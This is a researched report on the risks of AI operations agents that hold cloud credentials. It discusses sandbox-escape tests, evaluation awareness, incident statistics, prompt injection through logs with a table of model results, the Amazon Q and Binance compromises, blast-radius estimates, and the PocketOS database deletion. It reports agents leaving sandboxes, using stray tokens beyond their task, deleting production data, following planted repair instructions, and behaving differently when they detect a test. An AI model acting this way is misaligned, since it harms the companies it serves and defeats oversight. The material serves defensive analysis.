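Most other tests of operations agents measure whether the agent completes its task, not whether it acts on the wrong target or too broadly. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) tests agents on building and configuring software, spotting problems while it runs, fixing them, and writing tests for the fix. Other benchmarks break a simulated cloud service and measure whether the agent can restore it. Abuzakuk and colleagues likewise measured how often their agent succeeded. Such scores help someone decide whether an agent can do the job, but unless the benchmark also checks for side effects, an agent that restarts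 every service to repair one gets full credit.

### Newer models and Anthropic's sandbox test

The agents in UnderSpecBench mostly went wrong by guessing. An agent can also exceed its limits because something beyond them would help it finish its task, as happened at PocketOS, the customer in the Railway case. Anthropic has tested its newest models for this. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They deliberately weakened each sandbox and left something useful outside it.

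*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test, which has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 types of faulty sandbox, including containers and virtual machines. Each scenario sets an ordinary operations task and places a file, a credential or a simulated internet service outside the sandbox. The prompt may stress urgency or tell the agent to search for what it needs, but it never gives permission to leave the sandbox. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the faulty one, so nothing real is at risk.

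Anthropic counts how often a model reaches outside or tries to, how often it uses what it finds, and how often it does so without good reason to think it is allowed. Mythos 5 used what it found without such reason in 25.8% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

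Unjustified use fell more than tenfold between Mythos 5 and the newest models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic also found Mythos 5.2 less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. The improvement matters beyond the few organisations with access to Mythos because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

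According to 杨, Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better, though it thinks training on examples of respecting boundaries probably helped. When the instructions described the sandbox, stated what was off limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. This fits UnderSpecBench's finding that naming the target prevents many mistakes.

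Anthropic then added a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on commands before they run. With all three measures in place, unjustified use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. But a model that fails in none of 1,700 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of almost 0.2%, or one in 500. A busy agent in a badly configured sandbox might encounter 500 situations like these in a few months. Anthropic warns that the measures don't replace a properly secured sandbox, and that the results aren't real-world probabilities, since it designed the scenarios to elicit unjustified use.

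Newer models are also better at noticing tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which are separate from the sandbox test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal workings found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model leaves a planted credential alone because it recognises the bait, its good score is weak evidence of what it would do with a real one.

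The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had internet access and the usual safeguards were off. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Why incident counts give no rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study from the data security company Cyera, appears at first to show how often agents cause damage at work. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports, reviewed the results by hand, and identified 344 cases relevant to businesses. By their count, autonomous AI systems caused direct harm to an organisation in 188 of those cases, with no outside attacker involved.

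Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of tasks in which one could have happened, and nobody knows the second number. If agents had carried out a million tasks with access to production in that period, 188 failures would be about one in 5,300, which would worry most companies. If they had carried out a billion, the rate would be one in 5.3 million, which is probably lower than any human team could achieve.

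The growth in cases has the same problem. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. That is plausible, but if the number of agents grew faster than the number of accidents, accidents per agent fell even as the total rose. Journalists and users may also have started reporting accidents they would have ignored a year earlier.

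The number of failures is also uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that many companies keep quiet about leaked passwords or excessive permissions, and that some never notice them, so the count is probably too low. Dramatic deletions are also more likely to become public than small ones that were quickly fixed. On the other hand, some of the cases are single complaints that users posted on GitHub, such as one that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, between the user's trading accounts without permission. The collection also includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers, which has little to do with cloud credentials.

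It is unclear what the 188 counts, because elsewhere the same article gives it as the number of cases that directly involved companies' production environments. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, or 218 together, which matches neither the 188 nor the 344. Cyera also has a commercial interest, as *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series on the same dangers that accompanied the launch of its product Agent Guardian. These problems do not show that the incidents are untrue, and the collection is useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. It suggests that deletion is a leading problem, with 65 of the 137 cases of real-world damage.

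Anthropic's figures show how much a measured incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three plus a fourth it had discovered in the meantime, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower only because most of the added transcripts came from settings where such a break-in was much less likely or impossible.

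The rate also depends on whether it is measured per completion or per task. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single model responses. An agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. At 200 completions per task, a rate just under 0.01% could mean a problem in up to 2% of tasks, if each unwanted action occurred in a different task.

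A company can get a better figure for its own agents by counting the changes they make to live systems and how many of those somebody had to undo. It first needs a way to distinguish the agents' changes from the developers', because the cloud provider's log alone doesn't separate them when agents run on developers' own credentials.

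## How attackers can misuse an agent that has cloud access

If an agent deletes a database by mistake, the cloud provider receives the same request as if an attacker had tricked the agent into it. But a low failure rate protects less against attackers than against accidents. If an agent fails in one situation out of 500, that situation may rarely come up by accident, and the mistake may do little harm. An attacker who discovers the situation can recreate it, choose the target and keep trying. Clearer instructions prevented many mistakes in UnderSpecBench and in Anthropic's sandbox test, but they help less when an attacker is adding instructions too.

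### How text in a log can lead to a harmful repair

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it and take it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its task and the output of its tools as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the user's text from the rest.

Operations agents read a lot of text that outsiders can write. Customers write support tickets, and outside contributors write comments in open-source code. Whoever runs a tool server writes the descriptions of what each tool does. Programs routinely copy users' input into logs, which look like internal records, and alerts often quote the logs.

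Suppose an attacker visits the online shop and enters a fake note from the shop's engineers as the delivery address. In the note, the attacker blames a missing permission for checkout failures and claims that the standard fix is to widen the checkout program's access. The entry makes the program fail, and the program logs it with the error. An agent investigating the failure reads the note and widens the access, because the explanation fits the symptom and the agent is allowed to make the change. The checkout program now has far more access than it needs, which the attacker can exploit because they already know how to make it malfunction.

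AWS accepts the change because the agent's credential allows it, even though the visitor never had an AWS credential.

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, by falsifying the evidence it relies on. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked before. The attacker sends false reports that a sound encryption library fails and a malicious one succeeds, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not flag these reports.

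### Tests with manipulated logs and monitoring data

Attackers can use false monitoring data to make an agent harm the system it manages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which specially crafted requests produced misleading monitoring data, and agents that acted on it compromised the clusters (groups of machines) they were managing.

The most detailed source on success rates is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a test from April 2026. Shah planted 32 malicious texts among realistic content in AWS logs, error reports and build output, and added ten harmless records for comparison. The planted commands would have widened permissions, copied data out, changed settings, created resources or run the attacker's own code. Some of the texts were obvious, while others imitated company repair procedures, with invented reference numbers.

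Eight models investigated these records using tools to read them and run commands, but Shah's software intercepted every command before it could take effect. Each model encountered each planted text five times per prompt, for 160 runs. The first three columns of figures are for a prompt that allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. The last column is for a prompt that told it to report its findings and not fix anything.

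| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
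| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with planted texts, so its 15.6% rate is little evidence that the texts influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but its rate of dangerous commands rose from zero with harmless records to 19.4% with planted texts, so the texts still seem to have affected it. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and did not validate the method, so some of them may have been reasonable repairs.

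The disguised texts worked better than the obvious ones. GPT-4o resisted one obvious text in all five runs but followed a fake repair procedure in all five runs with a disguised one. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was, "The resolution is documented in the logs."

Shah concludes that noticing an attack doesn't stop a model from running dangerous commands. In one case, Gemini recognised a text as suspicious and removed the address to which the command would have sent data, but ran the rest, which changed a production setting. This case is better evidence than Sonnet's totals. Sonnet noticed the attack in 115 of 160 runs and ran something dangerous in 31, but those may be entirely different runs.

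The cloud providers' prompt injection filters hardly helped. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 texts and Google's detected none, though both detected the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log formatting. AWS's filter doesn't inspect tool results, so Shah slightly overstates the finding by writing that log formatting defeats all three providers' filters. Google told Shah that its bug bounty programme doesn't cover ways around these filters.

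All eight models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these rates don't describe current agents. Shah also didn't test any commercial operations agent, and many of those have narrower tools. On the other hand, Shah wrote the texts by hand and didn't adapt them to each model, whereas a determined attacker would. Even Sonnet's zero out of 160 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, which is high if an attacker can retry as often as they like by crashing a checkout page.

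### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive instruction into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension had a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

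The code ran when a developer opened the extension, and the attacker had designed it to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. AWS's notice doesn't describe the instruction for the agent, but Shah reports that it was to delete stored files, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

A syntax error in the code prevented the call, and AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using the old version. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what the attacker called Amazon's "AI security theater". The attacker may therefore never have wanted the code to work, but AWS's release process would also have shipped a working version.

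### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An attacker who controls an employee's computer may not need prompt injection, because the company's AI tools already accept that employee's requests. This may have happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance published its findings on 3 November. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the theft took five months to prepare:

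- **June:** Engineer A, who worked on the infrastructure for Binance's wallets, installed a malicious copy of a developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about A's role and colleagues.
- **September:** The attackers staged job interviews with Engineer B and sent a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** They used an internal AI tool through B's computer to take over A's new computer and that of Engineer C. On A's, they found a token for deploying containers.
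- **29 October:** They logged on to C's computer, deployed a container with A's stolen credentials and ran a malicious script.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the script attacked the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers.

The attackers therefore needed infrastructure access, but they got it from a token on a laptop. Neither account links the AI tool to the container's deployment, explains how the tool helped the attackers take over the other computers, or shows that the tool was an agent. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the controls were too weak.

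Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the theft. The other steps, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, needed no AI. Segal's reading fits the published facts, so the theft is good evidence about the risk of powerful tokens on laptops but weak evidence about agents.

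### Keeping write access away from agents that read untrusted text

The most dependable defence against prompt injection is to deny write access to any agent that reads text from outsiders. Shah argues that if an agent can only read logs and look up resources, no planted text can make it widen permissions or run an attacker's code. The agent's permissions block these actions even if the model follows the planted text. Telling the agent not to change anything is a weaker defence. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of runs despite that instruction.

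Read access still carries some risk. Azure's agent can send emails and post messages without approval even in Review mode, so planted text could make it send confidential log entries to an outsider. People can also easily misjudge which commands are harmless. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* warned of prompt injection through malicious files that the assistants opened with simple commands such as `find` and `grep`. The assistants could run these commands without approval, even though `find` can also start other programs.

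The drawback is that a read-only agent can't restart a failed service at night, so somebody has to get up and do it. Shah didn't measure how much less useful the restriction makes an agent, and the providers don't seem to have published a comparison either. But AWS offered its operations agent in read-only form for months, which suggests that customers find diagnosis useful by itself.

### Separating diagnosis from repair

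A company that wants automatic repairs can divide the work between a diagnosing agent that reads the logs but has no write access and a repairing agent that has write access but never sees the logs. An attacker may still reach the repairing agent through what the diagnosing agent passes to it. If that is a free-form summary, it may repeat an instruction the attacker put in the logs, and the repairing agent will receive it from a source it trusts. AWS's chain, in which a coding agent acts on an investigating agent's findings, could be exposed to this attack unless something checks the findings or the resulting code.

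Summaries seem particularly easy to corrupt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, against prompt injection in security logs, using 200 logs per condition. Attacks succeeded much more often when the model summarised logs than when it classified them or recommended a response.

A safer design has the diagnosing agent fill in a short form that names an operation from a fixed list and a target from the company's inventory. An ordinary program can check the form before the repairing agent receives it. In the shop example, the list would include restarting the checkout program but not widening its access. An attacker could still cause a needless restart, but nothing worse than the most harmful operation on the list.

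The list also rules out legitimate repairs that aren't on it, such as restoring the firewall rule in Takayama's test of AWS's agent.

There is little evidence of how well this separation stops attacks. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that splits diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers can find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there. The paper also describes a cloud engineering system with strict identity checks, limited permissions and isolation, in which every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. These results are encouraging for reliability, but they don't measure how often an attacker's text passes from one stage to the next.

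Companies can also clean the monitoring data before an agent reads it. In the experiment with misleading monitoring data, a cleaning method based on the data's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. But that result covers only one set of attacks, and Shah cites earlier research in which attackers adapted to the eight defences tested and got past all of them. Cleaning can also remove the clue an engineer needs, such as the odd address that crashed the checkout program.

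Removing suspicious text doesn't help against false measurements. To detect them, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends comparing the events that programs sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one customer or key accounts for most of the reported failures. The second check can raise false alarms that someone has to investigate, since a customer with an unusual setup may really have most of the failures.

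### Checking tools and extensions

Amazon itself released the malicious version of Amazon Q, so checking that an extension comes from its official publisher would not have caught it. A company could instead wait a week or two before installing new versions, which gives others time to find problems. For tool servers, it could save the tool descriptions it has approved and block any tool whose description changes. Staff would then have to review every legitimate update, and it is unclear how many attacks this would stop.

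Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that could make the Amazon Q extensions run commands hidden in a malicious project if the developer opened the project and chose to trust it. SC Media reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to steal active cloud credentials. AWS learned of it on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May, which most users received automatically. A company that held back updates would have stayed exposed for longer, so companies that delay updates need a faster way to install security fixes.

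According to SC Media, the security company Wiz listed fake coding tests among the ways to deliver such a project, months before a fake test helped attackers get into Binance. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software. He says this costs nothing, though it does take developers some time, and it protects cloud credentials only if nobody copies them onto the machine.

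## Estimating how much damage one credential could do

The agent that deleted PocketOS's production data sent one request naming one storage volume, but its token allowed much more. Railway issues tokens for a project, a workspace or a whole account. According to Abdelwahab, this token covered the whole account, including every workspace the user belonged to.

Engineers call the damage that a mistake could cause its blast radius. A command's blast radius is everything it could damage, and a credential's is everything that all the commands it permits could damage together. At PocketOS, the command's blast radius was one volume and its backups, while the credential's was the entire account. Someone who reviews a command can limit what that command does, but the company chooses the credential's blast radius when it issues the credential.

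*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines the blast radius as whatever a mistake or an attacker can reach before some system has to make another authorisation decision. By this definition, a warning in the prompt doesn't shrink the blast radius, because the agent can still do everything it could do before.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formula for agents that delegate work to other agents:

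`BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ budget(p) − used(p)}`

Here R(S(p)) is the set of resources that agent p's permissions cover, and blast(r) is the damage rating, between 0 and 1, that the company gives resource r. Each agent has a damage budget, and each action uses up some of it. An agent with a budget of 0.3 could delete three test databases rated 0.1 each, but never a production database rated 0.8. The paper proves that a sub-agent's blast radius never exceeds that of the agent that delegated to it. But the proof assumes that delegation only narrows permissions, which is false in any cloud account where an agent can take on a role more powerful than its own.

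### Reach, dependants, undo and delay

The loss depends on which resources the credential reaches, what else relies on them, whether anyone can undo the action, and how long the damage goes unnoticed. It helps to estimate these separately because an action can rate high on one and low on another. An agent that restarts every server in a company affects many systems but does little lasting harm, while one that deletes a single encryption key may make years of data unreadable.

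Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much the ability to undo mistakes matters. They gave four small open models routine tasks that contained hazards, on nine database systems with their default settings. When an agent destroyed specially marked rows, they tried to restore them with whatever recovery features the system had. Agents destroyed marked rows in 62 of 432 runs on Cassandra, and recovery worked every time. They did so in 59 runs on PostgreSQL, and the loss was permanent in all of them. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, whereas PostgreSQL has nothing to restore from unless someone has set up backups. Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, but the databases' recovery features would be the same.

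The option to undo a deletion can also expire. ClickHouse, another of the nine, by default lets users restore a table only within 480 seconds of dropping it. Kaya and colleagues tried the recovery within seconds, so they got the best possible result. Under that default, an engineer who notices after ten minutes can no longer restore the table this way.

The agent's own report is not a reliable way to detect damage. In at least a fifth of the damaging runs, the agent either wrote no report or wrote one that overlooked or denied the damage. Usually it had used up its 15 turns before it could write one. Kaya and colleagues instead recommend comparing the database's state before and after the agent's work.

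### Taking stock of a credential

The first step is to list the permissions in force, which are often wider than the role someone remembers granting. Google Cloud arranges resources in a hierarchy of organisation, folders and projects. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, each resource combines its own permissions with those it inherits from the levels above. If an agent is an Editor of a whole project, making it a Viewer of one database in that project doesn't reduce its access. To see the permissions a project inherits, an engineer needs rights on the levels above it. An engineer with those rights can run `gcloud beta projects get-ancestors-iam-policy` with the option `--include-deny` to list every policy that allows or denies access to the project.

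The list should also cover permissions the agent could acquire, including those that come with any password it can read. Jarmak's examples are a backup administrator's role that the agent can assume, an access policy it can edit, an administrator's token it can read, and a helper service that acts on its behalf. Kaya and colleagues tested this by leaving a database administrator's password in an ordinary table. Agents with restricted permissions came across the password in 106 of 4,032 runs and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the database had just blocked.

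The next step is to mark the actions that delete, replace or expose something. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) sorts AWS permissions by what an attacker could do with them, such as destroying data, stealing it, gaining further privileges or switching off logs. It sorts mainly by keyword but makes exceptions for permissions that sound milder than they are. For example, it treats permission to update a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand) as a way to gain privileges, because the function may have more rights than the person or agent editing it.

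Searching for keywords misses some dangerous actions. The replacement of a resource is easy to overlook because an ordinary edit can trigger it, as when Terraform recreates a database to encrypt it. Permissions can also allow more than their names suggest. In Cassandra, the permission to modify a table also allows emptying it, and MongoDB's standard read-and-write role allows dropping whole collections of data.

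Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude judged each call without seeing what the customer's wider system did with it, and the calls it classed as irreversible included sending emails to customers. Even at 0.8%, an agent making a million calls a month would take 8,000 irreversible actions in that month.

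Tracing what depends on the resource helps show how much damage each marked action could do. The permissions don't list these dependants, which may belong to someone else. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) describes GitHub credentials that an infrastructure supplier had left in a public web file. The credentials gave full access to software that a country's major banks used, so a bank that checked only its own credentials would have missed the danger. Within a company, connection logs show which programs have used a database, though last month's logs may not include a report that runs once a quarter.

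The next step is to mark the resources that share an account, a state file or a storage volume, because one mistake can destroy them together. Kaya and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club, an online learning community, ran `terraform destroy` with an outdated state file. The command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS's support team held internally.

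Backups kept beside the live data are especially exposed. In Kaya and colleagues' tests with default settings, 215 of the 392 runs with permanent data loss destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. This is partly because one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list that left out the backup.

Finally, the estimate should include how long recovery takes, preferably measured in a rehearsal, and how long the damage can still be undone. If the credential reaches 40 databases, the recovery time for one isn't enough, because a team may not be able to restore them all at once. Atlassian had backups of its deleted sites, but some customers waited two weeks to get theirs back.

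For the online shop with the slow database, part of the result might look like this (all entries are invented):

| Resource | Worst permitted action | What depends on it | What it shares | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders database | Delete | Checkout, invoices, warehouse | State file with the web servers | 3 hours, from a snapshot |
| Database snapshots | Delete | Recovery of the orders database | Account with the database | None |
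| Web servers | Delete | The website | State file with the database | 20 minutes, from the code |

The second row makes the first much worse, because a credential that can delete the snapshots as well as the database turns a three-hour outage into permanent data loss.

### An invented example of expected loss

Suppose an agent does 5,000 tasks a month and takes a wrong destructive action once in 10,000 tasks on average. The expected number of these actions is 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5 a month. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a month without one is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. Over a year, that chance exceeds 99%.

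Suppose also that losing a database permanently costs the company $50,000, while undoing a deletion costs $1,000. In the worst case, one event destroys every database the token reaches:

| Databases in reach | Undo | Loss per event | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 40 | Yes | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | No | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,000 | $1,000 |

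Limiting the credential to 2 databases instead of 40 cuts the cost of each event from $2 million to $100,000, while the expected number of events stays at 0.5 a month. For better behaviour alone to save as much on average, the agent could err only once in 200,000 tasks. The company could then expect one event every 40 months, but that event would still cost $2 million, which a small company might not survive.

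Undo saves even more in this example, but only if someone notices in time. If the company catches four events out of five before the undo expires, the average event with 40 databases in reach costs $432,000 rather than $40,000, and most of that comes from the events it misses.

The table counts everything within the credential's blast radius, but many mistakes do less damage. If the agent deletes just one database, the loss is $50,000 with either token. With the narrower token, though, the cloud service refuses requests to delete any of the 38 databases the agent doesn't need, so only the two it does need are at risk.

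Kaya and colleagues found a similar limit when they restricted which operations the agents could use, following the vendors' advice where it existed. On the database Valkey, the number of runs that permanently destroyed original data, not just the backup copy, fell from 48 to zero out of 432. Most of those losses had come from commands that empty whole databases, which the restricted settings block. On PostgreSQL, the number stayed at 21 because the settings still allowed agents to delete rows.

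### Why the error rate is the least certain number

A company can count the databases a token can access, but it can only guess at the agent's error rate. That rate depends on how often a task contains a hazard and how often the agent fails to avoid it.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how often known hazards lead agents to make mistakes. They rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. In one of the incidents, in July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The tests used the production database in one version of the rebuilt project and a temporary database in the other. Across all the incidents, agents built on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard,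 depending on the model, and in at most 1% of runs without it.

Suppose the agent in the example errs in 25% of tasks that contain a hazard and in no other tasks. If one task in 2,500 contains a hazard, the agent errs once in 10,000 tasks, as assumed above. If one task in 250 contains a hazard, the same agent errs once in 1,000 tasks, and the company should expect five events a month. Few companies know how many of their tasks contain such a hazard.

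A company can record its own agents' failures, but destructive ones are usually too rare to give a precise rate. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports 118 failures that one operator logged over about six weeks, six of which were destructive or risky. If such failures occur independently, a count of six is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 13 every six weeks.

The agent in the example would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a destructive error before the company could be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below one in 10,000. That would take six months, and the company may well have switched to a new model by then. Checking what the credential can reach is much quicker. Jarmak recommends attempting a forbidden action with the agent's credential to confirm that the service refuses it, and repeating the test whenever a role or tool changes. The test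 should target something disposable, in case the service allows the action.

### Separate accounts, state files and cells

If 40 databases share one account and one state file, limiting a mistake to two of them takes careful work. Companies can make this easier by dividing the databases among several accounts and state files.

Separate cloud accounts are the most general way to limit the damage one credential can do, because by default a credential for one AWS account doesn't work in another. AWS recommends keeping production apart from other environments and notes that separate accounts can contain misconfigurations and attacks. If each of 20 accounts holds two databases, an agent confined to one account could destroy at most two of the 40, even with full rights there. A role that works in every account removes this protection.

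Each account also needs its own access rules, logs and billing records, so the company needs shared tools to manage them. Cloud Guru's *5 Tips for Starting Your Organization with Multiple AWS Accounts* warns that an over-engineered account structure can hinder a company, and advises companies to build only what they can currently benefit from.

Smaller state files limit what a Terraform command can destroy. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, warns in *Workspace Best Practices* that an operation on one resource can affect any other in the same state file. It recommends separating resources that change often from those that rarely change, and resources that hold data from those that Terraform can rebuild. It also recommends dividing them by team. In the shop, the database would have its own state file, so running `terraform destroy` on the web servers would not delete the database.

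This division limits the damage one command can do, but not the damage the credential allows. If one credential covers both the servers and the database, the agent can still load the other state file or delete the database with a different tool. The division therefore works best when each part also has its own credential.

Smaller state files make some changes more awkward. The web servers need the database's address, which is now in another state file, so the database team has to publish it and give the servers' configuration access to it. A change that affects both parts takes two plans, which someone has to apply in the right order.

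A service can be divided into cells, which are complete, independent copies that each handle some of its customers. In an example from AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), a service has ten cells, and a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected. But splitting a service into n cells would by itself produce n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact, so the total impact would stay the same. AWS argues that the total still falls, because engineers can test small cells more thoroughly and repair them faster.

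How much cells reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes depends on how the agent works. If each task concerns just one cell, having ten cells doesn't increase the number of mistakes, and each mistake reaches only a tenth of the customers. If the agent has to repeat every change in all ten cells, it has about ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Cells then help mainly because a bad change can be noticed in the first cell and stopped before it reaches the others.

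Anything the cells share, such as a database or a credential that works in all of them, can undo the benefit. AWS therefore encourages a separate account for each cell. The router that directs customers to their cells remains shared, so AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible.

Cells are also the most expensive of these divisions. AWS warns that they make the architecture more complex, bring high infrastructure costs and require specialised tools, and it recommends them mainly for services where any downtime does great harm. A small company would probably do better to put production in its own account and give the databases their own state file and credential.

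## Limiting the agent's credentials

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it encountered a credential that did not work. It then found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a storage volume. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

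Some reports date the deletion to 25 April instead of 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although that day was a Saturday. The error probably comes from the post in which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* shows the post with the date 25 April, but Crane was writing about the previous afternoon and mentions 23 April as the day before the deletion.

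### Where PocketOS and Railway disagree

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Crane also says customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively has full access. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, replies that narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest scope available.

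Each is partly right. Railway did offer tokens that worked in only one environment, so Crane is wrong on that point. But Railway describes no token in its dashboard that allows domain changes but not deletions. If the domains belonged to the production site, as seems likely, even the narrowest token for the job would probably have let the agent delete the production volume.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the request destroyed both and left PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps offsite copies, and that the old deletion route only made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Rental firms had spent Saturday morning without records of who was collecting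 a car.

Crane calls Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, and blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not stop the agent. Abdelwahab stresses that nobody told the agent to delete anything, but concedes that Railway's token page led customers towards more access than they needed. Neither says much about PocketOS's own role in leaving a working token in a file the agent could read. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is believable, but even a token that could only remove domains could have taken the company's site offline.

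When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. A model generated this text in reply to an accusing question, though Crane presents it as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems write from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. The agent may well have correctly listed the checks it skipped, and a transcript of its session could confirm that, but not what the agent says it assumed.

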